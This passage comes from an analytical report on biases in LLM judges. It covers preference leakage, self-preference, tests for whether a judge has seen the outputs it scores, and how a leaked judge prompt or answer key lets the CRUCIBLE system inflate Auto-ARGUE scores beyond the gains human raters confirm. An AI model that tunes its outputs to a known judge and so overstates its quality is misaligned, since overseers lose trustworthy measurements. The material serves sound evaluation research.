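- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training, gave 5.2%. The students first learned from human-written answers, then from the generator's choices between pairs of their own responses.
- Four of the generator's answers placed in the prompt as examples, with no further training, gave −2.7%.

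The score for supervised fine-tuning is probably so much higher than for DPO because only supervised fine-tuning trains the student to copy its teacher's text. In DPO, the student learns which of its own responses to prefer, so it picks up less of the teacher's style.

The preference leakage score only captures what one judge rewards and the other does not, so the 5.2% does not show that preference training against a judge is safe. If a student learned to exploit an error that GPT-4o and Gemini share, both judges would give its outputs higher scores and the leakage score would stay at zero.

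### What the judges respond to

Judges may favour models trained on their own text, their "students", because they recognise them. The researchers tested this by asking each judge whether a response came from its student. The judges were right 41.0% to 53.2% of the time when shown one response, and 29.8% to 52.0% of the time when shown two and asked to pick, where guessing would have given 50%. The students' outputs did differ enough for BERT, a much smaller language model fine-tuned as a classifier, to identify which of the three students had written a response 82.4% of the time, against 33% for guessing. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* cites other work in which students' outputs often kept identifiable traces of their teachers.

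Asking a judge whether it recognises a system's outputs is a poor screening test, because a judge can prefer its student's outputs without recognising them. If outputs from systems with known teachers are available, training a small classifier on them is a better way to find a stylistic link, but a link alone doesn't show that the judge rewards the shared style.

The effect was weakest on mathematics questions, which have definite answers, and stronger on writing and programming. It was also stronger when a judge's stated reason was something like fairness than when it was completeness. One sentence in the paper says that the effect is stronger on objective questions, which contradicts these measurements. If the same pattern holds for the court summariser, its marks for clear writing would be more affected than its marks for naming the right parties.

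To find out which features matter, Li and colleagues had Qwen 3 8B rewrite the responses to remove their distinctive style, format or wording while keeping the meaning. They used Gemini 2.0 as a judge because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available.

| Responses judged | GPT and Gemini | LLaMA and Gemini | GPT and LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
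| Format removed | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

Removing style or format roughly halved the GPT and Gemini score but lowered the LLaMA and Gemini score by only about four points. Changing the wording had less effect. These results fit the idea that judges reward surface features students have copied. However, there was no control in which Qwen rewrote the text without trying to remove anything, so some of the drop might come from passing every response through the same rewriter, which would make the responses more alike.

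More thorough rewriting may not remove the remaining preference. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced judges' preference for their own text. When they neutralised the stylistic differences more completely, the preference came back. They suggest that judges can recognise and prefer their own text on many levels of meaning, so hiding the style leaves other cues.

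Predictability might also be part of the mechanism. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied judges grading other models from their own family and measured how likely each judge would have been to write the text it graded. On average, a judge gave each token (a word or piece of a word) about twice the probability when the text came from its own family. Taking this into account reduced the statistical link between family and preference by 61%, though the remainder was still significant. The paper does not call predictability the cause, since some other property of a related model's text may make it both more predictable and more appealing.

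### Corrections that have been tried

Li and colleagues also tested five ways of correcting a judge, using comparisons that people had already labelled. GPT-4 was the "target" model whose side might benefit. They measured the outcome with Error Bias, which is the difference between two error rates:

Error Bias is the share of the other side's wins that the judge gives to the target, minus the share of the target's wins that the judge gives to the other side.

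A "win" here means that people preferred the response. A judge that errs equally often in both directions scores zero.

| Correction | Error Bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warn the judge against favouring its own side | 18.3 |
| Have the judge reason step by step first | 15.6 |
| Paraphrase the text before judging | 18.7 |
| Auto-calibration (subtract one overall estimate of the bias) | 20.7 |
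| Contextual calibration (estimate the bias separately for each kind of comparison) | 7.3 |

Telling the judge to be impartial did not help. Contextual calibration worked best, but it needs a separate set of comparisons similar to those being evaluated, and the evaluator has to know which response to mark down.

It is unclear how much of the 17.8 was favouritism, because the paper describes its data in two ways. According to the main text, one response in each pair came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. According to the appendix, the pairs compared GPT-4 itself with such a student, and GPT-4 would presumably win most of those on merit. Error Bias can be large even for a perfectly fair judge when one side is usually better and the human labels contain mistakes.

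If GPT-4's response is truly better in 80 of 100 pairs and people mislabel one pair in five, they will give GPT-4 68 wins and the other side 32. Of those 32, 16 are mistakes, so a judge that is always right will award half of them to GPT-4. Only 4 of GPT-4's 68 wins are mistakes, so the judge will award 6% of them to the other side. The difference, its Error Bias, would be 44 points even though the judge favours neither side. Contextual calibration may well reduce preference leakage, but these figures don't show by how much.

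### Whether ability or taste could explain the scores

Differences in the judges' ability can produce a preference leakage score in much the same way. Suppose judge A is perfect, judge B guesses, and A's student deserves to win 70% of the time. Judge A will give A's student a win rate of 70% and judge B will give it 50%, so the score is 0.20 ÷ (4 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 20.8%, although neither judge favours either student. If B's student deserved to win 70% of the time instead, the score would be −20.8%.

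Random errors alone can't explain the difference between the judges, however, because they pull a win rate towards 50% but not past it. In the worked example, GPT-4o gave its own student a win rate of 55.1% while Gemini gave the same student 36.8%, so the two judges disagree about which student is better. With 805 questions, a win rate of 55.1% is also unlikely to differ from 50% by chance.

A shared preference for certain styles is harder to rule out. Suppose Gemini tends to write long, structured answers because they score well by its own standards. A student trained on its text would learn to write the same way, and Gemini would give the student's answers high scores. Whether those scores are inflated depends on whether the system's intended users would also like the answers. The main experiments have no human labels at scale, so they measure disagreement between judges but can't show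 which judge is more accurate.

Li and colleagues looked for the effect on real leaderboards. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on GPT text, ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by a GPT-4 model, than on LMArena, where people vote. The judge itself ranked one place higher. Because the comparison covers only three models on a list of about 40, a shift of that size could easily have another cause, such as the two leaderboards using different questions.

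Awuni and colleagues come closer to separating favouritism from quality. They had Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 judge smaller models from all four families, with every judge seeing every pair of answers in both orders. When they measured bias by how much each judge preferred its own family's answers to other families' answers, the result closely tracked the quality of each family's answers, with a correlation of 0.95. Qwen appeared heavily biased, at 16 points, and Yi appeared unbiased. When they instead measured how much better a family's answers did with that family's judge than with the other judges, Qwen and Yi both scored 7.6 points. The preference leakage score also compares different judges on the same answers, so it has the same protection against differences in the students' quality.

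All four families showed a lift, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7. Gemma's is the hardest to attribute to ability, because the Gemma judge gave its relative's answers 54.3% support, while the other three judges averaged 45.9%. The estimate also barely changed on a subset of answers after accounting for blind human ratings. The raters agreed on only about two-thirds of the items they labelled, so smaller differences in quality could still be affecting the result. A lift of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in an AlpacaEval 2.0 top ten.

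### What newer models show

The closest thing to a repeat with current models is *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), which studied an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 coaching scenarios with example feedback, and the researchers trained two small models, Granite 4.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol then graded the small models' feedback on 200 further scenarios. If Claude favoured models trained on its own family's text, its marks should have risen further above GPT's as each small model was trained on more of that text.

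The predicted effect did not appear for both students on any of the seven criteria. On correctness, marked from 0 to 1, the gap between the judges' marks widened by 0.109 for the Qwen student but narrowed by 0.053 for the Granite student. Of the nine changes statistically distinguishable from zero, three went in the predicted direction and six in the opposite one.

On preference leakage, the result is closer to inconclusive than to negative, because the design could easily have missed a real effect. Every student had learned from Claude, so the study had no student of another teacher for comparison. If 1,000 examples were enough to teach Claude's style, any favouritism would have been present from the start, and adding more examples would have changed little. Each student also had only one training run, GPT-6.1 Sol was an unusually harsh judge on several criteria, and no dental expert graded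 anything.

The evidence is better controlled for judges grading text written by related models themselves, rather than by students trained on that text. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, measures how much more often a judge prefers a related model's answers than people do, then subtracts the same figure for six control judges. GPT-5 favoured GPT-4o-mini by 5.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6 points and Claude 3 Opus by 6.3. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0. These results are of the same order of magnitude as the preference leakage study's same-series score of 8.9%, which would be about 4.5 points per judge if the bias were split evenly.

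Not every judge favours related models. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five recent models judge 4,000 comparisons on which people had voted. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each favoured their own provider's systems more than the voters did. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured Anthropic's systems less than the voters did. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had no preference for OpenAI's systems but strongly favoured Anthropic's.

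Results on self-preference are just as mixed. In *EduIllustrate* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview graded illustrated explanations of 20 problems. Gemini gave its own explanations 88.8%, while GPT-5 gave them 79.6%. GPT-5 gave its own 81.8%, 20.6 points more than Gemini gave them, and ranked itself first, although Gemini ranked it last. Each judge scored its own explanations higher than the other judge did, so one judge being harsher overall can't explain both gaps. Averaging the two gaps cancels any constant difference in harshness and leaves 14.9 points in each judge's favour.

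By contrast, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference across ten judges after controlling for quality. Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw gap between its scores for its own work and for others', but nearly every other judge also rated its work highly. The rest of the apparent bias came from two judges that gave inflated ratings and barely distinguished good work from bad. Self-preference also varied widely between judges, so an average near zero doesn't mean any particular judge is unbiased.

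For the court summariser, the closest measurements come from judges and generators in the same family, and they mostly show an advantage of 3 to 8 points of win rate. If the summariser leads a rival trained on unrelated text by less than that, the judge's verdict alone isn't enough to decide which is better. A judge from another family would help, as long as it has no links to either system. The 23.6% and 27.9% scores apply to a closer relationship, in which one model both wrote the training data and graded the results. No one has yet repeated that experiment with current models and enough human labels to say how much of the gap is inflation.

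## Testing whether a judge has seen the outputs it scores

One row of the court summariser's exposure table is marked "unknown", because the judge's developer may have collected the company's published summaries in a web crawl. The company can't inspect the judge's training data, so it has to test the judge from outside for signs of exposure. Researchers developed most such tests for models that take benchmarks, and the tests are unreliable even there. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies, which found no method that works consistently across types of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training.

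### Comparing dates

The easiest test is to compare dates, since a judge cannot have trained on a summary written after its training ended. Developers often publish a training cutoff, the date at which the training data ends, but later stages of training may add newer text, so the judge's release date is a safer limit.

Neither date helps if the provider has since changed the model behind the name. Several model names in *LLM Judges as Raters* were aliases that could later point to a different version, so the study had every judge rescore the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection.

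If every summary is newer than the judge, the judge has not seen them, but it may have seen earlier summaries by the same system, or text by the model that wrote the system's training examples. If the summaries are older than the judge, the judge could have seen them, but the dates don't show whether the crawl reached them, the developer kept them, or they affected any score.

### Testing recognition

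Simply asking a judge whether it has seen a text is a poor test. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) turned machine-learning conference submissions into research proposals and asked judges whether they recognised the proposals. The researchers counted a claim of recognition only if they could verify it against the original paper's title. Google's Gemma 3 made claims that failed this check 36% of the time.

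Qwen 3.6 passed the check on 29% of proposals, compared with 12% for the earlier Qwen 3.5. Even a verified title doesn't prove that the paper was in the training data, because the judge might have seen the title in another paper's references or inferred it from the proposal.

Recognition does not show that the judge's scores changed. The difference between the two Qwen versions' scores was 0.155 standard deviations (SD) larger on recognised proposals, but those proposals were also older and rated higher by reviewers, averaging 5.08 against 3.72 for the rest. Disguising the titles cut recognition from 29% to 3%, and the estimated effect on scores was 0.095 SD, with an interval that included zero.

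An exploratory analysis of the Gemma judges found a clearer link. Gemma 4 was more favourable than Gemma 3 to recognised proposals, even after allowing for year, length and reviewers' scores. Some other property of well-known papers could still explain this.

Court summaries have no titles to check, but the company could test whether the judge can continue a summary from its opening. *LLM Judges as Raters* gave its judges the first 150 words of each essay and measured how closely their continuations matched the original. It used newly generated essays as a control, since formulaic writing is easy to continue even for a judge that has never seen it. The test flagged none of the 22 combinations of judge and essay collection, although one collection dated from 2012.

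A positive result on this test would be good evidence of exposure, but a negative result rules out little beyond near word-for-word memory. A judge could learn a system's habits from thousands of summaries without memorising any of them. It could then favour that system's outputs without recognising them, as judges can with the outputs of their student models.

### Comparing old and new outputs

The next test checks whether prior exposure affects scores. When models are being benchmarked, the usual version compares their results on problems from before and after their training cutoff. *Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek models and GPT-4o did much worse on newer problems from LeetCode, a programming site, which suggests that they had seen the older ones.

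To test a judge, the company can have the same version of the summariser write new summaries, then ask people and the judge to score both the old and new summaries. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Summaries | Judge | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published before the judge's cutoff | 7.4 | 6.6 | 0.8 |
| Newly written | 7.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |

The judge overrates both sets, but it overrates the old one by 0.3 points more. The human scores matter because the old summaries may simply be better.

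The new summaries should cover the same rulings as the old ones. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that nearly all their judges were more accurate on questions from their training data than on unfamiliar ones, even when the answers were new. If the new summaries covered new rulings, the company could mistake the judge's knowledge of the old rulings for knowledge of the old summaries. New rulings are still useful as a separate comparison, but if the cutoff is recent, there may be too few of them for a precise result.

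A clear difference in scores between the old and new summaries of the same rulings would suggest that the judge treats the particular texts it may have seen differently from equivalent ones. Finding no difference would be less informative, because the new summaries have the same style as the old, and a judge that had learned to favour that style would overrate both sets equally.

### Comparing judge versions

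If the company published its summaries in May, it could compare a version of the judge from before May with a later one. A rise in the summaries' scores would be strong evidence of contamination if the two versions differed only in whether they had seen the summaries. In practice, the later version may also differ in its other training data, training method and size. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, call this problem evaluator-replacement ambiguity. When a result changes with the judge, knowing the judge's accuracy isn't enough to explain why.

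A judge's marks often change a lot between model versions, even when the graded text stays the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared five pairs of versions on the same Portuguese essays, and the average mark changed by 19 to 133 points out of 1,000. One update to Claude Sonnet raised the average by 45 points, and the next lowered it by 133.

Zhang and Yang studied such changes in more detail, using open models whose weights they could keep fixed. They assembled 348 proposals from submissions made between 2022 and 2026, and locked their prompts and analysis code before each stage. Forty-eight proposals formed an anchor set, which included 12 sound and 12 flawed ones. The figures below come from the other 300.

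| Update | Change in average score | Top 30% replaced | Pairs tied after update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | +0.33 SD | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | −0.11 SD | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | +0.45 SD | 59% | 86% |

The Gemma change was not distinguishable from zero. In two commercial pairs tested later, GPT-5.5 was 0.73 SD harsher than GPT-5.4, but the larger of two DeepSeek models was 0.42 SD more lenient than the smaller.

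After the Mistral update, the judge gave 93% of proposals the same score. The average score also rose, which could have misled a team with outputs in the pool into suspecting that the new version had trained on them. With so many ties, the tie-breaking rule mostly determines which proposals make the top 30%, and a random selection would have replaced 70% of them. The old version was also inconsistent, replacing 38% of its own top 30% when it scored the proposals again. In a separate analysis that allowed for such noise, the update accounted for about 14 percentage points of the turnover.

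The new Mistral model could still tell good proposals from bad. It wrote specific comments on each one, and the defects it listed separated sound anchors from flawed ones better than the old version's did. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in its scores, and when it reviewed code, it gave its most common score in only 31% of cases. The problem was in how the model turned its assessment into a number under that prompt, which is not evidence that it had seen the outputs.

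Zhang and Yang also tested whether the gaps arose because one version had more information about the papers. If so, giving both versions the same facts should have closed the gaps. As a placebo, they gave the judges general statements about the field with no information about the particular proposal. On the Qwen pair, the gap was 0.32 SD with the rubric alone, 0.24 with real facts and 0.15 with placebo facts. Without the placebo, the reduction from 0.32 to 0.24 would have looked like an effect of the facts. Across Qwen and Gemma, real facts did not close significantly more of the gap than the placebo.

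Recognised proposals may have differed. For the Qwen pair, the extra gap on these proposals fell from 0.155 SD to 0.041 with real facts, but was 0.164 with the placebo. Prior knowledge would produce that pattern, but a direct test of the difference was not statistically significant. The facts were also low-level, covered only about 5% of the weaknesses reviewers identified, and would not offset a preference for familiar prose.

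Comparing proposals by year gives a cleaner check on Qwen. Qwen's update raised scores by 0.29 SD on the 2026 proposals, which were newer than the models' training cutoffs. The rise for earlier years was between 0.23 and 0.49 SD, so exposure to the papers can't explain most of the rise.

To use a version comparison as a contamination test, the company would therefore need control summaries that neither version could have seen. The estimate would be

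(change in scores for exposed summaries) − (change in scores for control summaries).

The controls must match the exposed summaries in quality, because an update to the judge can change the scores of good and bad work differently. Compared with Gemma 3, Gemma 4 scored the weakest third of proposals 0.80 SD lower and the strongest third 0.43 SD higher. If the company's summaries were strong and its controls weak, the effect of an update like this could be mistaken for 1.23 SD of favouritism. Each version should also score every summary and control several times, to separate the update's effect from noise.

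With good controls, a positive result would show that the newer version favours the exposed summaries for a reason that doesn't apply to the controls. Exposure would be a plausible reason, though not the only one. If the test included enough summaries to detect an effect, a negative result would limit how large that effect could be.

Zhang and Yang propose a simpler check, running about 200 calls on an anchor set before adopting a new judge. If most scores collapse to one value, they advise against using the judge. If the ranking changes, they would rescore the old outputs, and if only the average moves, they would recalibrate. The check shows how the scores changed, but not whether contamination caused the change.

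### Looking for shared mistakes

A judge and a system can also share faults without either having seen the other's text, because both may have learned from the same material. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, first released in April 2026, looks for such links between models in the questions they get wrong.

Agreement alone can't show whether two models are independent. Two competent models often agree because each found the right answer, but they may also agree because they saw the same leaked benchmark or learned from the same teacher model. Shared wrong answers are more informative because there are usually many ways to be wrong. However, many models will fail the same hard questions, so the framework compares the number of shared failures with the number expected from each question's difficulty.

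Its first measure is the Behavioral Entanglement Index (BEI), which is the average over all questions of

easiness × (F − p₁p₂).

F is 1 if both models fail the question and 0 otherwise. Easiness is the share of the other models that answer correctly, and p₁ and p₂ are the two models' estimated chances of failing a question of that easiness. Suppose each model fails 10% of the questions at some easy level. If the failures were independent, both models would fail the same 1% of the questions. If both fail the same 4%, the extra three percentage points raise the index.

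The second measure, Cumulative Information Gain (CIG), applies to multiple-choice questions that both models get wrong. It measures how much more often they choose the same wrong option than that option's popularity with other models would predict. Matches get more weight on questions where they rarely happen by chance.

The researchers calculated both measures for 18 models from six families, using 1,000 biology and psychology questions. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B had the strongest link on both measures. Some models from different companies were linked as strongly as models from the same company. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had a CIG of 0.0525, almost the same as the 0.0523 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

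Three of the models then judged answers to 1,000 law and business questions. For each judge and model, the study compared the judge's precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) on that model's answers with its precision overall. Judges tended to have lower precision on answers from models that shared more failures with them. The rank correlation was 0.51 for BEI and 0.52 for CIG, and was 0.44 and 0.46 on a set of mathematics problems. The raw number of times two models gave the same wrong answer did not predict the judges' precision.

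Those correlations may overstate the bias, because precision also depends on how often the graded model is right. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. Its precision is 95% for a model that is right 80% of the time, and 82% for one that is right half the time. The judge would appear too generous to the weaker model, even though it treats both the same. Weaker models also have more failures that could be shared, so differences in ability could produce part of the correlation.

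The framework's practical benefit was also small. Giving less weight to judges with strong links to the system or to one another raised the three-judge panel's accuracy from 84.7% under majority voting to 88.2%, but weighting the judges by accuracy alone achieved 88.1%.

The company could apply the framework by giving the judge and the summariser's underlying model the same factual questions about rulings, using questions with known answers. An excess of shared mistakes would be a reason to doubt that the judge can catch the summariser's errors, but it wouldn't show what caused the overlap. An excess near zero would not rule out shared stylistic preferences, which factual questions don't measure.

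### What happens when a judge trains on a system's outputs

The most direct way to measure contamination is to deliberately train a judge on a system's outputs and see how its scores change. The closest experiments come from work on improving judges, and they mostly used labelled outputs. Labels can teach a judge which of the system's outputs are bad, so exposure may lower scores as well as raise them.

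*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies reward models, which learn from pairs of answers to give each answer a numerical score. In every round, the current system answered 1,000 instructions, and a much larger model labelled the better answer in each pair, in place of human labellers. The researchers trained a new reward model on those labels and then optimised the system against it.

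Over four rounds, the reward model's scores became less inflated relative to the larger model's, even though the reward model had seen more of the system's outputs. Some inflation remained at the end. More training data could explain part of the improvement, and combining the data from every round worked best. But using only the latest round's data, which kept the amount constant, also clearly beat the first round.

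Singh and colleagues found a similar benefit for LLM judges. They trained judges on labelled answers from either older, weaker models or newer, stronger ones, then tested them on the stronger models' answers. Training on the stronger models' answers improved accuracy in every setting, by up to 7.6 percentage points. But both answers in each test pair came from the same model, so the experiment could not detect a general preference for that model's text, which would have raised both scores equally.

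*J-Zero* (2026) repeatedly adapted a judge to the system being trained. The judge's accuracy on a general benchmark rose from 92.61% to 93.95%, so the adaptation did not make it a worse judge overall. That benchmark doesn't measure whether the judge came to score that system more generously.

Exposure can do more harm when the judge supplies its own labels. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied a driving critic, a learned model that scores proposed routes and is trained on new proposals in each round. The researchers compared the improvement measured by the critic with the improvement on a hidden test in another city, using a driving score from 0 to 1. After one round, the critic overstated the improvement by 0.095 when trained on its own preferences and by 0.045 when trained on true scores.

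Both figures include real improvements that failed to carry over to the new city, so they don't measure the critic's error alone. In the robot experiments, the hidden test used similar conditions, and most of the discrepancy came from the judge. In one round, a classifier that had trained on its own labels accepted 65 of 196 failed attempts. These judges were not language models, and the driving comparison shows the effect of different labels rather than of exposure itself.

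A web crawl would give the judge the company's summaries without labels, and there is almost no direct evidence about this case. Zhang and Yang describe this kind of contamination as a known but unmeasured concern, and their own recognition test found only traces of prior exposure. Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment doesn't test this case, because their judges never graded text they had trained on. No published experiment appears to have trained an LLM judge on a system's unlabelled outputs and checked the change in its scores against human ratings.

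The company could run such an experiment with an open model. It would train one copy of the judge on its own summaries and another on the same number of summaries of the same rulings from an unrelated source. Both copies, and people, would then score new summaries from each source. The second copy would be a control, showing how much any extra training on summaries changes the scores. The company can't run this experiment on a closed judge, so it has to leave that row of its table as "unknown" unless the dates rule out exposure.

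## What a leaked judge prompt or answer key adds to a score

The court summariser's exposure table also lists people who have read the judge's prompt and a model that helped write its answer key. In *Insider Knowledge* (January 2026), Dietz and colleagues measured how much such knowledge can raise scores. They built a report-writing system and gave it progressively more information about its judge.

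### The task and the judge

The task came from NeuCLIR 2024, a track in the TREC evaluation campaign. Each request has a title, a problem statement and some background on the person asking. The system must write an English report, with citations, based on ten million documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi. For each of the 19 requests, TREC's assessors read relevant documents in the original language and wrote roughly 10 to 20 gold nuggets. The researchers chose this collection because the assessors wrote the nuggets without help from a language model. If a model had proposed them, a system built on a similar model might have produced the same ones.

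The judge was Auto-ARGUE, an open-source program that ran on Llama 3.3 70B. It goes through a report sentence by sentence, using one prompt to check whether the sentence answers a gold nugget and another to check whether the cited document supports it. From the results it calculates several scores, including:

nugget recall = gold nuggets covered ÷ all gold nuggets

nugget density = gold nuggets covered ÷ sentences in the report

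citation support = supported citations ÷ all citations

Suppose a report has 12 sentences with one citation each. It covers 9 of 15 gold nuggets, and the judge accepts 9 of the citations. Its nugget recall is then 0.60, and its nugget density and citation support are both 0.75.

### How CRUCIBLE writes a report

The researchers' system, CRUCIBLE, turns this method of evaluation into a method of writing. The judge looks for answers to a list of questions, so CRUCIBLE writes a list of its own and answers it. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe the steps:

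1. CRUCIBLE retrieves documents, has Llama summarise each one, and has it write question-and-answer pairs from the summaries. It merges duplicates and keeps the best 20 as its "system nuggets".
2. For each system nugget, it searches the documents for a passage that answers the question. It condenses the passage into one self-contained sentence and records the model's confidence.
3. It can then check the candidate sentences and discard those that fail.
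4. It keeps the most confident sentence for each nugget, or up to 5 or 20 in longer reports, and joins them together. Each sentence cites the document it came from.

One request was about the lawsuits over Roundup, a weedkiller sold by Bayer. A system nugget was the question of how many cases Bayer had lost so far. CRUCIBLE found a passage and wrote that Bayer had lost three cases in which the complainant alleged that Roundup contained glyphosate, which CRUCIBLE called carcinogenic.

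Auto-ARGUE compares that sentence with the gold nuggets, which include a question about what the lawsuits allege. The sentence also answers this question, so the judge counts the nugget as covered even though CRUCIBLE was answering a different one. The judge then checks whether the cited document supports the sentence and, if so, counts the citation as well.

When CRUCIBLE has the judge's prompts, it runs both checks itself in step 3. It tests whether the source supports the sentence and whether the sentence answers the system nugget about lost cases.

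None of the scores measures how well the report reads as a whole. In the system paper, Dietz and colleagues argue that sentence order doesn't affect readability because each sentence stands alone, but they did not test this with readers.

### What each level of knowledge added

The researchers estimated the value of knowing only the metric by comparing CRUCIBLE with GINGER, which also builds reports from nuggets but was designed for a different evaluation. CRUCIBLE scored 16% to 100% higher, depending on the measure.

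This is weak evidence, because the two systems differ in much more than their developers' knowledge of the metric. GINGER's released code doesn't produce citations, so the researchers had to add them. BulletPoints, a top entry in the original NeuCLIR evaluation, is a fairer comparison. In the system paper, CRUCIBLE led BulletPoints only modestly in nugget recall (0.584 to 0.508), and BulletPoints had better citation support (0.835 to 0.595).

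CRUCIBLE may also have had access to more than the metric at this level. *HLTCOE Evaluation Team at TREC 2025* (Dietz, Li and colleagues) reports that the version the team entered in TREC 2025 ranked its questions with a classifier trained on NeuCLIR's human nuggets. If the NeuCLIR experiments used the same classifier, even the plain version used information from the answer key.

The other two levels give cleaner comparisons because they compare CRUCIBLE with itself. The percentages below are relative to the plain version, so a 20% gain on a score of 0.75 would raise it to 0.90.

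| What CRUCIBLE used | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's citation check | Citation support | +18% to +20% |
| Citation check, plus nugget check on the source passage | Citation support | +24% to +33% |
| Judge's nugget check | Nugget density | +11% in short reports, +33% in medium, +140% in long |
| Judge's nugget check | Share of sentences covering a gold nugget | +3% to +7% |
| Gold nuggets | Nugget recall | +44% to +59% |
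| Gold nuggets and the judge's checks | All four measures | Scores of 0.97 to 0.99 |

Filtering generally lowered nugget recall, because it only removes sentences. Suppose the nugget check deletes four sentences from the 12-sentence report above because they don't answer CRUCIBLE's own questions, and one of them was the only sentence that answered a particular gold nugget. Recall falls from 9/15 to 8/15, or from 0.60 to 0.53. Density rises from 9/12 to 8/8, or from 0.75 to 1.00, although the report contains less information.

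Short reports sometimes gained recall from filtering. CRUCIBLE filters before it selects, so deleting a bad sentence probably made room for the next candidate.

The 18% to 20% gain comes from a version of CRUCIBLE in which a bug left the instructions out of the extraction prompt. The system paper reports corrected results, which show a larger effect from filtering. Using both checks raised citation support from 0.595 to 0.932, while nugget recall fell from 0.584 to 0.562. The effect also depended on how CRUCIBLE found its documents. When it used only those from which it had drawn its nuggets, filtering raised citation support from 0.666 to 0.830.

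These experiments measure the combined effect of having the judge's prompt and its model. CRUCIBLE ran the judge's checks on the judge's own model, so it could see each verdict in advance, apart from random variation. A developer with the prompt but not the model would predict the verdicts less accurately, and the experiments don't measure how much of the gain would remain.

### How much of the gain was real

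Auto-ARGUE produced all of these scores. The team also compared two reports on the Bayer lawsuits by eye, but the result was inconclusive, and a single pair read by the people who built the system would be too little evidence to settle the question. The plain report gave a wide range of figures on pending cases, lost cases and settlements, while the one built with inside knowledge identified the parties more clearly.

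After a manual inspection described in the system paper, Dietz and colleagues concluded that the original citations had not been wrong. The filter favoured sentences whose support was spelled out in the source passage. That helps a reader who wants to check a claim, but it is a smaller improvement than a jump from 0.595 to 0.932 suggests.

The team entered several versions of CRUCIBLE in two TREC 2025 tracks. In RAGTIME, where systems write reports based on news in four languages, Auto-ARGUE's early results gave every filtered version between 0.97 and 0.99 for citation support. In the RAG track, where systems write answers of up to 400 words with a citation for each sentence (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*), human annotators gave three filtered versions 0.59, 0.69 and 0.80 on a similar measure. *Insider Knowledge*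 treats this contrast as a sign that the filter had exploited a weakness in the judge's prompt.

The contrast is hard to interpret because the two tracks used different requests and documents, and nobody in the RAG track checked the citations of an unfiltered version by hand. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) allows a better comparison because it gives both automatic and mostly human scores for the same RAGTIME reports.

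| Version of CRUCIBLE | RAGTIME, Auto-ARGUE | RAGTIME, mostly human | RAG track, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.827 | 0.487 | Not judged |
| Citation check | 0.946 | 0.541 | 0.585 |
| Citation and nugget checks | 0.940 | 0.549 | 0.686 |
| Both checks, with sentences extracted from questions alone | 0.961 | 0.559 | 0.798 |

Human scores for the three filtered versions differed widely in the RAG track but hardly at all in RAGTIME. Much of the spread in the RAG track may therefore come from the track itself rather than from differences that Auto-ARGUE missed. Auto-ARGUE still compressed some differences. Across the eight filtered versions in RAGTIME that had both human and Auto-ARGUE scores, the human scores ranged from 0.524 to 0.643, while Auto-ARGUE's ranged only from 0.920 to 0.961.

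The first two rows come closest to isolating the effect of the citation check. The judge's score rose by 0.119 and the human score by 0.054, so simple subtraction gives an inflation of 0.065, slightly more than half of the judge's rise.

That subtraction assumes that a point on the judge's scale equals a point on the human scale, which is doubtful here. A straight line fitted to the track's 37 other multilingual entries gives about 0.57 human points for each judge point. At that rate, the human score should have risen by 0.068, but it rose by 0.054. Leaving out the four weakest entries steepens the line and raises the expected rise to 0.10. The judge may therefore have overstated the real gain by anywhere from a quarter to a factor of two.

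Missing labels have little effect on the human-scored rise. After an error in assigning the work, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini filled in 7,961 of the 25,032 citation judgements. In NIST's table of results, the rise is 0.054 if every citation with a missing label counts as unsupported and 0.056 if every one counts as supported.

Filtered versions of CRUCIBLE also took the top four places for human-scored citation support, so at least part of their quality was real. Re-ranking search results with the UMBRELA judge had likewise brought a real improvement, though the measured gain was exaggerated. Filtering with the judge's own citation check may well improve a system, but the same check can't measure by how much.

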